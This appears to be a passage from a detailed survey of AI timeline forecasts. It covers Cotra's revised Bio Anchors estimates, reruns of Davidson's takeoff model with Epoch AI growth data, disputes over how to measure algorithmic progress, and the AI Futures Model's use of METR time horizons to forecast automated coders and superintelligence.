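Cotra had revised her forecast before most of those data existed. In 2022, two years after finishing most of Bio Anchors, she moved her median for TAI from 2050 to about 2040. Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from 50% to 60%. These were her overall views, not new outputs of the model, though the two had roughly agreed in 2020.

Most of the revision concerned the computation needed to train a transformative model. In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work in machine learning research would be enough, because AI that speeds up AI research tenfold would compress ten more years of progress into one. This narrower job needs a smaller model and a shorter horizon. She had expected long horizons mainly because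 a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, and she no longer thought the first such models would need to. She added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second, compared with the earlier average of about 32 seconds for her short-horizon anchor.

She decided that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times the 10¹⁷ FLOP she had assumed, but she kept the measured doubling time of 2.5 years for FLOP per dollar. At the 0.42 OOM a year used in the earlier worked example, a tenfold correction moves the crossing date about 2.4 years earlier. She also gave weight to the feedback that Davidson was then modeling, in which rising investment and AI itself speed up research, but she did not raise the rate of algorithmic progress directly.

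One new measurement pushed Cotra toward longer timelines. DeepMind's Chinchilla work had shown that a language model of a given size needs more training data than developers had been using. Bio Anchors fixes the model's size first, so this result raised its estimate of the compute needed for training. A reader objected that a more efficient training method could only bring AGI closer. That is true if the target is a level of performance, as in Epoch's Direct Approach, but not if it is a model size.

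Another reader pointed out that her new probabilities implied almost a 4% chance of TAI a year from 2036 to 2040 and only 1% a year in the decade after. Cotra defended the shape of the distribution, if not the exact numbers. She replied that spending was rising fast from a low base, and that if TAI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing that amount.

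She said the revision came mostly from thinking and talking with people, not from events. She worried that she might be clinging to her published view, but also that she might be biased toward short timelines. Most of her social circle believed in them, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her timelines were too long and almost none that they were too short. The ten-year shift is therefore weak evidence about growth rates, and it did not correct her largest error.

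### Expected and measured growth

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found that error in February 2026 by comparing the yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's measurements from 2020 to 2025. He judged that they were close on spending and price-performance. They had left out the length of training runs, which matters because running the same chips for twice as long yields twice as many operations. But they had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, and it had grown by about 200%.

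| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and price-performance | Close to the measured rates | – |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Included |
| Physical compute | About 2.8-fold (implied) | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The figure 3.6 appears twice in the table. In the left column it is the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected, and in the right column it is the measured growth in physical compute alone. The implied 2.8 is the expected 3.6 divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall.

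Davidson's median requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which leaves 12.5 OOM to cover. Under the crossing-date formula, growth of 3.6-fold a year (0.56 OOM) covers this gap in 22.5 years, around 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold a year (1.03 OOM) covers it in about 12 years, in 2032. These dates don't account for limits on spending, which would delay the crossing, or research done by AI, which would bring it forward.

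Changing one factor at a time confirms that the algorithmic rate mattered most:

- With the measured algorithmic rate and the old rate for physical compute, the date is about 2034.
- With the measured rate for physical compute and the old algorithmic rate, it is about 2039.

Cotra's decision to slow the ImageNet rate explains less than half of the algorithmic error. If she had used the 16-month halving time unchanged (growth of 1.68-fold a year), the formula would still give 2039. The remaining five years of the error come from the measurement itself. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs up to tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by the end of the 2010s, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements.

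The 3.6-fold rate only roughly summarizes two different models. Davidson read Bio Anchors as projecting growth of 0.36 OOM (2.3-fold) a year before the spending cap. In his own model, he projected about fivefold annual growth while spending on the largest run caught up, and 2.5-fold afterward. At a steady 2.5-fold, the formula gives 2051. The date of 2042 is close to his published median of 2043 partly by coincidence, since his model combined slower long-run growth with help from AI.

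Faster growth also makes the inherited requirement less important. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 1.8 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year, and by slightly less than one year if it is 10.7-fold. But plausible requirements still differ by several orders of magnitude, so the choice of requirement can easily move the forecast by about five years.

### A rerun of Davidson's model

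Alexander drew on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who had put Epoch AI's data into the version of the Full Takeoff Model on Epoch's website. Crox's figures differ somewhat from the ones in Astral Codex Ten. He gives growth in effective compute of about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original settings. Crox and Alexander both use threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, but Crox has physical compute growing four- to fivefold a year, while Alexander uses 3.6-fold without explaining the change.

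Crox made two changes to the model and reported the date of full automation after each:

| Settings | AI able to automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Original website settings | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Requirement lowered from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement moved the date by about eight years, and the growth rates moved it by five or six. The growth rates alone bring the model's date only to 2034. According to Astral Codex Ten, Crox's recalculation with Epoch's numbers puts AGI in 2030, which suggests that the growth rates account for the whole change. But 2030 is Crox's overall estimate, an average across three scenarios that all include a lower requirement than the original.

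He kept the growth rate of the world's total spending on chips unchanged, because the AI boom had not yet led to much more chip production. He raised the growth rate of the share that goes into the largest training run, so that the cost of that run rises 2.5-fold a year. He also raised the growth rate of spending on hardware research from 1% to 14% a year.

For software, a forecaster using Davidson's equation can match a measured growth rate by raising either the return *r* or the growth of research input. Crox kept Davidson's return of 1.25, which he thought Epoch's research supported, and set the growth of research input to 140% a year. Research input then multiplies by 2.4 each year, which multiplies efficiency by 2.4^1.25, or about 3. If he had kept Davidson's forecast of 25% growth in research input, he would have needed a return of about 4.9 to get the same result.

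The two settings give the same progress while people do the research but very different progress once AI does it. A return of 1.25 is only slightly above the level at which progress accelerates without additional chips, whereas a return of 4.9 would make it accelerate very rapidly. Crox's setting is the more cautious one. Its weakness is that it assumes research input grows 140% a year, far faster than the number of researchers. He defended it by arguing that developers should increase spending on research roughly in proportion to spending on compute, which implies that most of the extra input is compute for experiments.

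### A requirement measured from current systems

Crox's lower requirement replaces Cotra's brain anchors with an estimate of what AI could already do. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, with 1% to 10% as a reasonable range. METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own, had found that such systems matched human researchers working for about four hours on a set of research engineering problems. Crox acknowledged that it is hard to convert results like this into a percentage of tasks.

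He then estimated the effective compute of those systems. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ physical FLOP to train. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year since 2022, so training an equivalent model with 2022 algorithms would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He used API prices to estimate o1's effective compute at around 10²⁷ FLOP. In Davidson's model, AI that can automate all tasks needs about 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can automate 1% of them. If 10²⁷ FLOP is enough to automate 2.5% of tasks, automating all of them would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

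Unlike GATE, this method handles the base year correctly. It also has an advantage that Crox does not discuss, which is that a mistake about past algorithmic progress does not affect the result; only the future rate matters. If algorithms had improved more slowly than threefold a year since 2022, o1's effective compute would be lower, but the requirement would be too, because Crox measures it upward from o1, so the gap between them would stay the same.

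The length of that distance still comes from Davidson. Crox varied it in his scenarios, which he calculated in spreadsheets:

- In the central scenario, the gap is 6 OOM, growth in both compute and algorithms slows modestly, and full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028.
- In the aggressive scenario, AI could already do 10% of research tasks in 2024, the gap is 4.5 OOM, growth does not slow, and full automation arrives by the end of 2026.
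- In the conservative scenario, AI could do 1%, the gap is 8 OOM, growth slows sharply, and full automation arrives around 2035 or 2036.

The conservative scenario requires about 10³⁵ FLOP, close to Cotra's original median, and assumes much slower growth. It still reaches full automation well before 2040, the date the original settings give, partly because compute had already grown so much by 2024.

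### Compute and spending

Estimates of growth in physical compute agree fairly well. In early 2025, Epoch AI's figures for growth in training compute ranged from 4.1-fold a year for all notable models to fivefold for the largest language models. The compute used in Google DeepMind's largest runs had grown 4.9-fold a year, and in OpenAI's 5.3-fold. Comparing single models gives a similar rate of about fourfold a year, since GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022 and the largest run of any company by May 2025, including unreleased models, took perhaps 8 × 10²⁶. Most companies had not yet released a model trained with much more compute than GPT-4.

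Epoch's headline estimate was that training compute grew 4.6-fold a year, but its separate estimates for spending and hardware imply only 3.5-fold growth. Spending on the largest runs grew 2.6-fold a year, and hardware became about 35% more cost-effective. Part of the gap comes from the choice of years, since other periods give hardware gains of up to 60%. Longer training runs could explain much of the rest. If runs lengthen by a factor of 1.3 each year, a three-month run becomes a year-long run in about five years, and developers are unlikely to wait much longer than a year for a model. This source of growth, which Cotra and Davidson omitted, will therefore run out early.

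Measured spending depends on what a forecaster counts. Cotra projected that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year, cost about $400 million to train. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute of all kinds in 2024, so a single run can be a small fraction of a company's compute budget. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra and Davidson with more or less predicting the data center boom, but that boom also includes chips for experiments and for serving customers, which are not part of *S* in the formula.

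Growth cannot continue at this pace for long. Crox expected physical compute to stay on its trend only until about 2030, when the data centers for training and running the best models would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. He estimated that electricity would begin to limit training runs at around 10²⁹ FLOP, chip production and data at around 10³⁰, and communication inside data centers at around 10³¹. In the simple calculation above, reaching 10³⁶ effective FLOP in 2032 takes a physical run of about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which exceeds his estimated limits for electricity, chip production and data. If growth in physical compute instead drops to 1.5-fold a year after 2030 and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the calculation reaches 10³⁶ in about 2033. The delay is short because algorithms alone add almost half an order of magnitude a year, so the measured rate of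 algorithmic progress becomes the most important number in the forecast.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. The usual method is to choose a level of performance, find the least compute that any model has needed to reach it at each date, and fit a line through those points. If reaching the level took *C₁* FLOP at first and *C₂* FLOP *t* years later, efficiency grew by a factor of

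(*C₁* ÷ *C₂*)^(1/*t*)

a year. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released 21 months later, took 3.4 × 10²⁴ and scored higher on standard tests. The formula gives 2.8-fold progress a year, and because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model, the true figure is somewhat higher.

In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to far more ImageNet results than Hernandez and Brown had used. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, almost twice as fast as in the older study. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch extended the work to language models, using results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text datasets. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. This is the threefold figure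 that Crox and Alexander used. Ho and colleagues warned that they had few data points, had combined different evaluations, and could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data.

A different method compares older and newer models at the same compute and estimates how much more the older one would need to match the newer one. By this method, successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen models show roughly fourfold gains a year, though individual comparisons range from almost nothing to tenfold. Gains also vary by test. The compute Qwen models needed to reach a fixed score fell three- to tenfold a year on general knowledge and science questions, and more than tenfold a year on mathematics and coding.

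Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the total improvement in language models came from algorithms rather than compute. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 40%, but only from 5% to 15% in the years since the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use. If physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a 15% share corresponds to algorithmic growth of only 1.3-fold, the rate Cotra and Davidson had assumed. Ho does not consider the recent decline in the algorithmic share robust, and his informal estimate is closer to half, which would mean 4.5-fold growth. The threefold figure is therefore in the middle of a wide range, and some of the evidence supports the lower rate it replaced.

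Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had raised a more basic objection to Bio Anchors: he expected AI to advance through a change of method that no multiplier on compute could represent. Writing on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander found no such change by 2026. The closest was the arrival around 2024 of models that use more compute while answering, which sped up the growth in the length of tasks that models could complete. Alexander judged this too small to explain the error in Bio Anchors.

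### Gains that grow with scale

The formula *E = S × P × A* treats algorithmic efficiency as independent of the size of the training run, but this is false for some of the most important advances. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was modest on small runs and much larger on big ones.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that this effect accounts for most of the measured trend. Suppose that the efficiency advantage of Transformers over LSTMs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A developer who adopted Transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips would show a further tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency by 2025, or nearly 40% a year. The advantage of Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data also grows with scale.

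The argument relies on an analysis by Hans Gundlach and colleagues of individual changes to language models up to mid-2023. Using networks made of specialized parts, only some of which run at a time, roughly doubled efficiency. Five other well-known refinements together contributed less than a factor of 1.5. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* allows for changes that Gundlach and colleagues left out, and puts the total gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla, at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

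Astral Codex Ten identifies this same rate as the decisive error in Bio Anchors. The two claims are compatible, because a forecaster who counts effective compute in FLOP with 2020 algorithms should include gains that appear only at larger scale, since these are real savings relative to the old methods. In May 2025 one forecaster at the AI Futures Project raised an estimate of algorithmic progress from about fourfold to 6.3-fold a year for this reason, but noted that the size of the adjustment was highly uncertain.

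The two views give different forecasts once growth in compute slows. If most of the measured progress comes from running the same algorithms at larger scale, it slows when spending does. In the earlier case, where physical compute grows only 1.5-fold a year after 2030, a fall in algorithmic progress to 1.3-fold moves the crossing from 2033 to about 2038. None of the older models includes this connection, since they all multiply *A* by physical compute as if the two were independent.

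Crox listed two further distortions. Researchers underestimate progress if they use small runs to evaluate a method that does worse than its rivals at that scale but better on large runs. They overestimate it if they count adjustments that help one family of models but do not carry over to the next.

### Better data and double counting

Much of the recent improvement in language models has come from better training data. Developers filter out poor text, pay experts to write new material, and use strong models to generate examples for weaker ones (distillation). Better data lowers the compute needed to reach a given test score, so a forecaster who measures efficiency on tests counts the savings as algorithmic progress. Better data has much less effect on loss on a fixed collection of text, which is one reason estimates based on tests tend to be higher.

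A small reproduction of an old model shows how much the definition matters. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 at a cost of about $43,000. By 2026, nanochat, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a saving of about 600-fold in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
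|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Making better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Excluding hardware improvements, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The learning algorithms alone improved 1.3-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess and the model is tiny, so these figures are weak evidence about runs a million times larger, but they show that a forecaster could honestly report either annual rate.

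The same saving can also be counted twice in the formula. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, up from 1.68-fold in 2020. The older number is Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, so the most optimistic insider estimate and Bio Anchors started from the same study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that fourfold yearly gains over the seven years Amodei had worked on Transformers would multiply to about 16,000-fold, which seems far too high.

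One explanation is that some of his gains belong under hardware. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it can use falls from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time exchanging data. Its engineers then restore the 60% with better software, a 1.5-fold gain. A forecaster who had already counted the new chips at 60% would count that gain again under *A*. Similarly, when new chips run fast at lower numerical precision, the gain may be counted in both *P* and *A*. The critic has never trained a language model and wrote the criticism quickly, and Amodei may have meant only that the rate had reached fourfold recently. But any model that takes its hardware rate from one source and its algorithmic rate from another risks counting the same gain twice.

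### Catching up with the frontier

The highest recent estimates measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what an earlier model has already done. Frontier progress is a different quantity, the increase in the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute as algorithms improve. Hernandez and Brown measured catch-up progress, and any trend line drawn at a fixed level of performance also measures it.

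An analysis of models released from 2023 to 2025 combined Epoch's estimates of training compute with the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis calculates by averaging scores on ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, the analysis tracked over time the smallest training run that had reached that level. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels and by a weighted average of 57-fold, which means it halved about every three months or every two months, respectively.

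Estimates for individual levels ranged from about twofold a year to 30,000-fold. One critic suspected that a few models with wastefully large training runs, such as Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had produced the result. Removing both lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. However, newer models may be trained specifically for the benchmarks, and reasoning models do more of their computation after training, so training compute no longer reflects all the compute behind a good score. The analyst estimated 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. The critic predicted about a 13-fold fall for one level of the index and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

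The table gives the formula's crossing date for each of these rates, assuming a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year and GPT-3 as the starting point.

| What counts as algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms since 2018 | 1.3-fold | 2039 |
| Everything but hardware in the nanochat comparison | 1.9-fold | 2035 |
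| Compute needed for a fixed loss | 3-fold | 2032 |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 2031 |
| Catch-up on benchmarks, median | 16-fold | 2027 |
| Catch-up on benchmarks, weighted average | 57-fold | 2025 |

The dates in the first four rows span eight years, and all fall well before Cotra's original median. The last row gives a date that has already passed without AGI, partly because the formula applies a rate from 2023 to 2025 to earlier years. Catch-up is also the wrong quantity to use here, because an unknown part of it comes from distillation. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, which the developer of the first AGI will not have.

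## The AI Futures Model (2025 and 2026)

Crox estimated the compute requirement as an increase over the AI systems of 2024, but he still took the size of that increase from Davidson. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, estimated it another way. Its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, extrapolates measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and it doesn't use an estimate of the brain's computing power.

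### The forecast behind AI 2027

The model replaced one that the group had published eight months earlier alongside *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then the rest of AI research during 2027. When they wrote the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The simpler of the two timeline models behind the scenario extended the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI as productive as a company's whole coding staff would be if every member were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. With median parameters, the model gave January 2027 if task lengths grow at an accelerating rate and September 2028 if they grow at a steady exponential rate. The two lead forecasters set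 their own medians, 2030 for Eli Lifland and 2028 for Kokotajlo. For hardware, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* extended Epoch AI's trend of a 1.35-fold gain in chip efficiency each year.

### From a calendar trend to a compute requirement

Both models rely on METR's time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long skilled people take. METR's tasks come mostly from software and research. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR extrapolated this trend over calendar time to a horizon of one month (167 working hours) in 2030, and METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reaffirms that result.

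Extrapolating a trend over time assumes that its drivers will keep growing as before. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats growth in the time horizon as proportional to growth in compute and uses OpenAI's projection of its compute. Under these assumptions, AI becomes able to complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

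The AI Futures Model handles this by measuring the trend against effective compute instead of time:

1. The program simulates a "human-only" history, in which people do all the research, to get the effective compute available at each date.
2. It replaces each AI system's release date with the effective compute of that date, so that every METR measurement pairs a horizon with an amount of effective compute.
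3. It extends this new trend until the horizon reaches the length that the forecaster has chosen for an "automated coder". The effective compute at that point is the requirement.
4. It runs the full simulation, with AI helping and with projected changes in compute and staff, and finds the date on which effective compute reaches the requirement.

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Formally, it must match the output of the company's human coders working without AI while using no more than 5% of the company's compute.

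The third step needs some arithmetic. If the horizon doubles every *T* years while effective compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, one doubling costs *g × T* orders of magnitude. The model lets each doubling cost *d* times as much as the one before it, so *n* doublings cost

*g × T* × (1 − *dⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *d* equal to 1, each doubling requires as much as the last, the total is *n × g × T*, and the horizon grows exponentially. With *d* below 1, each doubling requires less than the last, and the total stays finite even for infinitely many doublings. The forecasters call this superexponential growth, and the model's website set *d* to 0.92 by default.

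If the best system's 80% time horizon is 30 minutes and doubles every six months, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, then the first doubling requires half an order of magnitude of growth in effective compute.

| Horizon that counts as an automated coder | Doublings needed | Added effective compute if *d* = 1 (OOM) | Added effective compute if *d* = 0.92 (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 12.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
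| 3 working years | 13.6 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| 130 working years | 19.0 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| Infinite | – | Never reached | 6.3 |

The choice of horizon matters a great deal if *d* is 1 but fairly little if *d* is 0.92. The forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon. In December 2025, Lifland's median was about 130 years and Kokotajlo's was three years.

The rate *g* cancels out of the date if growth is steady. The climb is *n × g × T* orders of magnitude at *g* a year, so it takes *n × T* years, which matches METR's calendar trend. An error in the algorithmic rate, the largest source of error in Bio Anchors, therefore doesn't change the date as long as it affects the past and the future equally. The base-year problem in GATE also disappears, because the model counts effective compute relative to present-day training methods and measures the requirement from present-day systems. The conversion affects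 the date only when growth changes. If *g* dropped from 1 to 0.6 in the example, a climb of 6.8 orders of magnitude would take 11 years instead of seven.

### Three stages

The first stage ends with the automated coder. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. The forecasters fix one point of the curve with their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today, and another by setting the share to 100% at the effective compute required for the automated coder. As in Davidson's model, the tasks AI can't yet do limit total coding output. Extra coders working in parallel also get in each other's way, so quadrupling coding labor only doubles its contribution.

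The model then combines coding labor with experiment compute. The two are slight complements, so a company with unlimited code but few chips soon runs out of ways to use the code. Experiment compute itself has diminishing returns, so a tenfold increase counts as about a 4.5-fold increase.

In the second stage, AIs automate what the forecasters call "research taste", the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. The forecasters assumed that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. An AI's taste, measured in standard deviations above the human median, rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. AIs replace the researchers they outperform, starting with the weakest, so average taste improves slowly at first. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the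 best human's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The model covers its progress to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence, defined by the group as AI twice as far above the best humans as the best are above the median professional. The speed of this stage depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker. In Lifland's median parameters, taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute, while the difficulty of finding new ideas rises with an exponent of 0.315. Because 0.248 is less than 0.315, taste alone cannot sustain an acceleration, and each doubling of the research speed-up would take about 20% longer than the last. The doublings do get faster in 38% of his simulations. Growth in compute speeds up this stage in either case.

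### What the model keeps, and where its numbers come from

Three parts of the older line survive. The model still measures progress in effective compute, and it still projects the compute of the leading developer. Software efficiency, *A*, still follows a semi-endogenous equation like Davidson's:

growth rate of *A* = research effort ÷ *A^β*

Over the long run, *A* doubles 1 ÷ *β* times for each doubling of research effort, or 3.2 times with a *β* of 0.315. Research effort already includes the diminishing returns to coding labor and experiment compute, so doubling both inputs raises it by a factor of 2^0.5 to 2^0.65, and software doubles 1.6 to 2.1 times. That range lies between the return of 1.25 that Davidson chose for consistency with Bio Anchors and the 2.5 he had measured.

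| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 5.5 months (Lifland) | METR's data, adjusted by judgment |
| Change in cost per doubling, *d* | 0.92 (default) | Judgment |
| Horizon of an automated coder | 3 to 130 years | Judgment |
| Efficiency of AI coders over time | Rises as capabilities get cheaper | Lifland's research and Epoch AI's price data |
| Speed-up of software research in late 2025 | 1.1-fold (Lifland) | Judgment |
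| Returns to experiment compute and labor | Exponents of 0.65 and 0.5 | Estimates of how human researchers would fare with more of each |
| Spread of research taste | 3.7-fold | Judgment; a survey of 12 people supported the shape of the curve |

Epoch AI contributed less to this model than to Davidson's model or GATE, and it did not supply the requirement. It supplied the hardware trend in the AI 2027 forecast, the price data in the table, and a dataset of company revenue that the group used as a rough check. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, which would take it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Effective compute grows faster in the model than in Epoch's measurements. Lifland reported that the model puts GPT-5 four orders of magnitude above GPT-4, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude a year over the 29 months between their releases.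 Alexander's table, built from Epoch's data, gives 1.03 a year.

The group traced brain-based forecasting from Moravec and Kurzweil to Cotra. It wrote that Davidson's model and GATE set their training requirements the same way as Bio Anchors but added the automation of AI research. It thought the brain-based forecasts had a surprisingly good record, but it stopped using the method because it judged that by 2025 benchmark trends gave better evidence about the training requirement. Brendan Halstead, who helped build the model, told a reader that it uses time horizons only to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder, and that Bio Anchors could supply that estimate instead. He added that he would have liked to try other methods before the launch.

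### The December 2025 forecast

With Lifland's parameters, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would come after 2085. Kokotajlo added one year to his model's output and arrived at 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for the superhuman researcher.

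These dates were much later than those of the AI 2027 model. For the old milestone, the superhuman coder, the new model gave December 2031 with median parameters, against January 2027 before. The group broke down the five-year difference:

| Reason for the delay | Years |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 |
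| Experiment compute now limits research | 1 |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from new data, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters implied. Most of the first row comes from correcting errors. In the old model, a permanent doubling of research speed permanently doubled the growth of software efficiency, even though ideas get harder to find. A bug also made its estimate of AI's help between the present and the superhuman coder too large.

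### Criticisms of extrapolating time horizons

Time horizons are imprecise. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses a correction that might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though anything from zero to 60% is possible. The benchmark was also running short of tasks longer than two hours, and human completion times for most of the longest tasks were estimated rather than measured.

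This affects the requirement less than it seems, because a 30% error is half a doubling, or a quarter of an order of magnitude in the example above. METR similarly defends its own trend by arguing that the slope matters and the exact horizon of any single model doesn't. But METR also warns that its 80% horizons, which the AI Futures Model uses, are not independent of the 50% ones. It fits both with a single two-parameter curve, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Kokotajlo had also noticed this problem and guessed it made little practical difference.

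The choice of tasks is a bigger source of error. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that, compared with METR's suite, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. Its author had expected a factor of four for the easy-to-check tasks. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings of the horizon, or more than two orders of magnitude of effective compute in the example if *d* is 1. The automated coder has to do the internal tasks, which METR's suite represents only roughly.

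The meaning of a horizon of years is also unclear. METR's tasks are all self-contained, and none includes human feedback along the way, while most months-long projects involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean doing a three-year project with a manager's normal supervision or doing it alone. One reader called 3 or 125 years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding to make experiments the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the longer figure and said it was a large part of why his own figure was lower. Another reader defended long requirements as a way to allow for tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down. The group defined a hypothetical extension of METR's suite to longer tasks, but nobody has run any AI system on it.

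The most consequential assumption is the value of *d*. METR calculates that changing this parameter alone can move the projected arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* found that raising *d* from 0.92 to 1 delayed the projected arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. In the website's fast scenario, raising it from 0.85 to 1 delayed that arrival from December 2027 to November 2034.

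The group argues for a *d* below 1 from the premise that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length. That AI would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches, so growth has to speed up at some point. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* replies that horizons mix two abilities, solving difficult problems and working through many steps without a fatal mistake. Intelligence can remove the limit set by difficulty but not the one set by mistakes. If a system has a constant chance *p* per hour of an unrecoverable error, its chance of finishing an *h*-hour task is (1 − *p*)^*h*. Its 80% horizon is then about 0.22 ÷ *p* hours, which is finite for any *p* above zero, and each doubling requires halving the error rate.

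Kokotajlo had answered a version of this. By his definition, a system has a horizon of *X* if it is the better choice for tasks much shorter than *X* and a person is the better choice for tasks much longer. People also make fatal mistakes, so an AI with a lower error rate than people would be the better choice at any length, and its horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so anyone who prefers one needs a different definition. His argument seems right about the end of the trend, but it doesn't show when the speed-up begins or that it is smooth, and a forecaster has to build assumptions about both into *d*.

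Recent data do not settle whether *d* is below 1. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined, including METR's 50% horizon, and attributes it to models trained to reason at length. Two separate straight lines fitted those three measures best. This fits a one-time change to a shorter doubling time better than a *d* below 1, which would bend the line gradually. Kokotajlo leaned toward the same view. He noted that other benchmarks had sped up too, and that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning from a low base, which they could not keep doing for long. Setting *d* to 1 and leaving his other parameters unchanged moved his model's date for an automated coder five years later, to 2034. With a four-month doubling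 time as well, the date was 2030.

Another reader objected to using *d* at all. The reader argued that a sharp rise in horizons as AI becomes more capable shows only how horizons relate to capability. It does not imply that capability will grow faster or that a given level of capability will be more useful for research. A forecaster who thought an automated coder needed a certain amount of effective compute should not lower that figure just because the measured horizon passes some threshold sooner. Lifland answered that a very long horizon is itself direct evidence that a system is an automated coder. His answer works only if the chosen threshold, which is a guess, is right.

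### Updates during 2026

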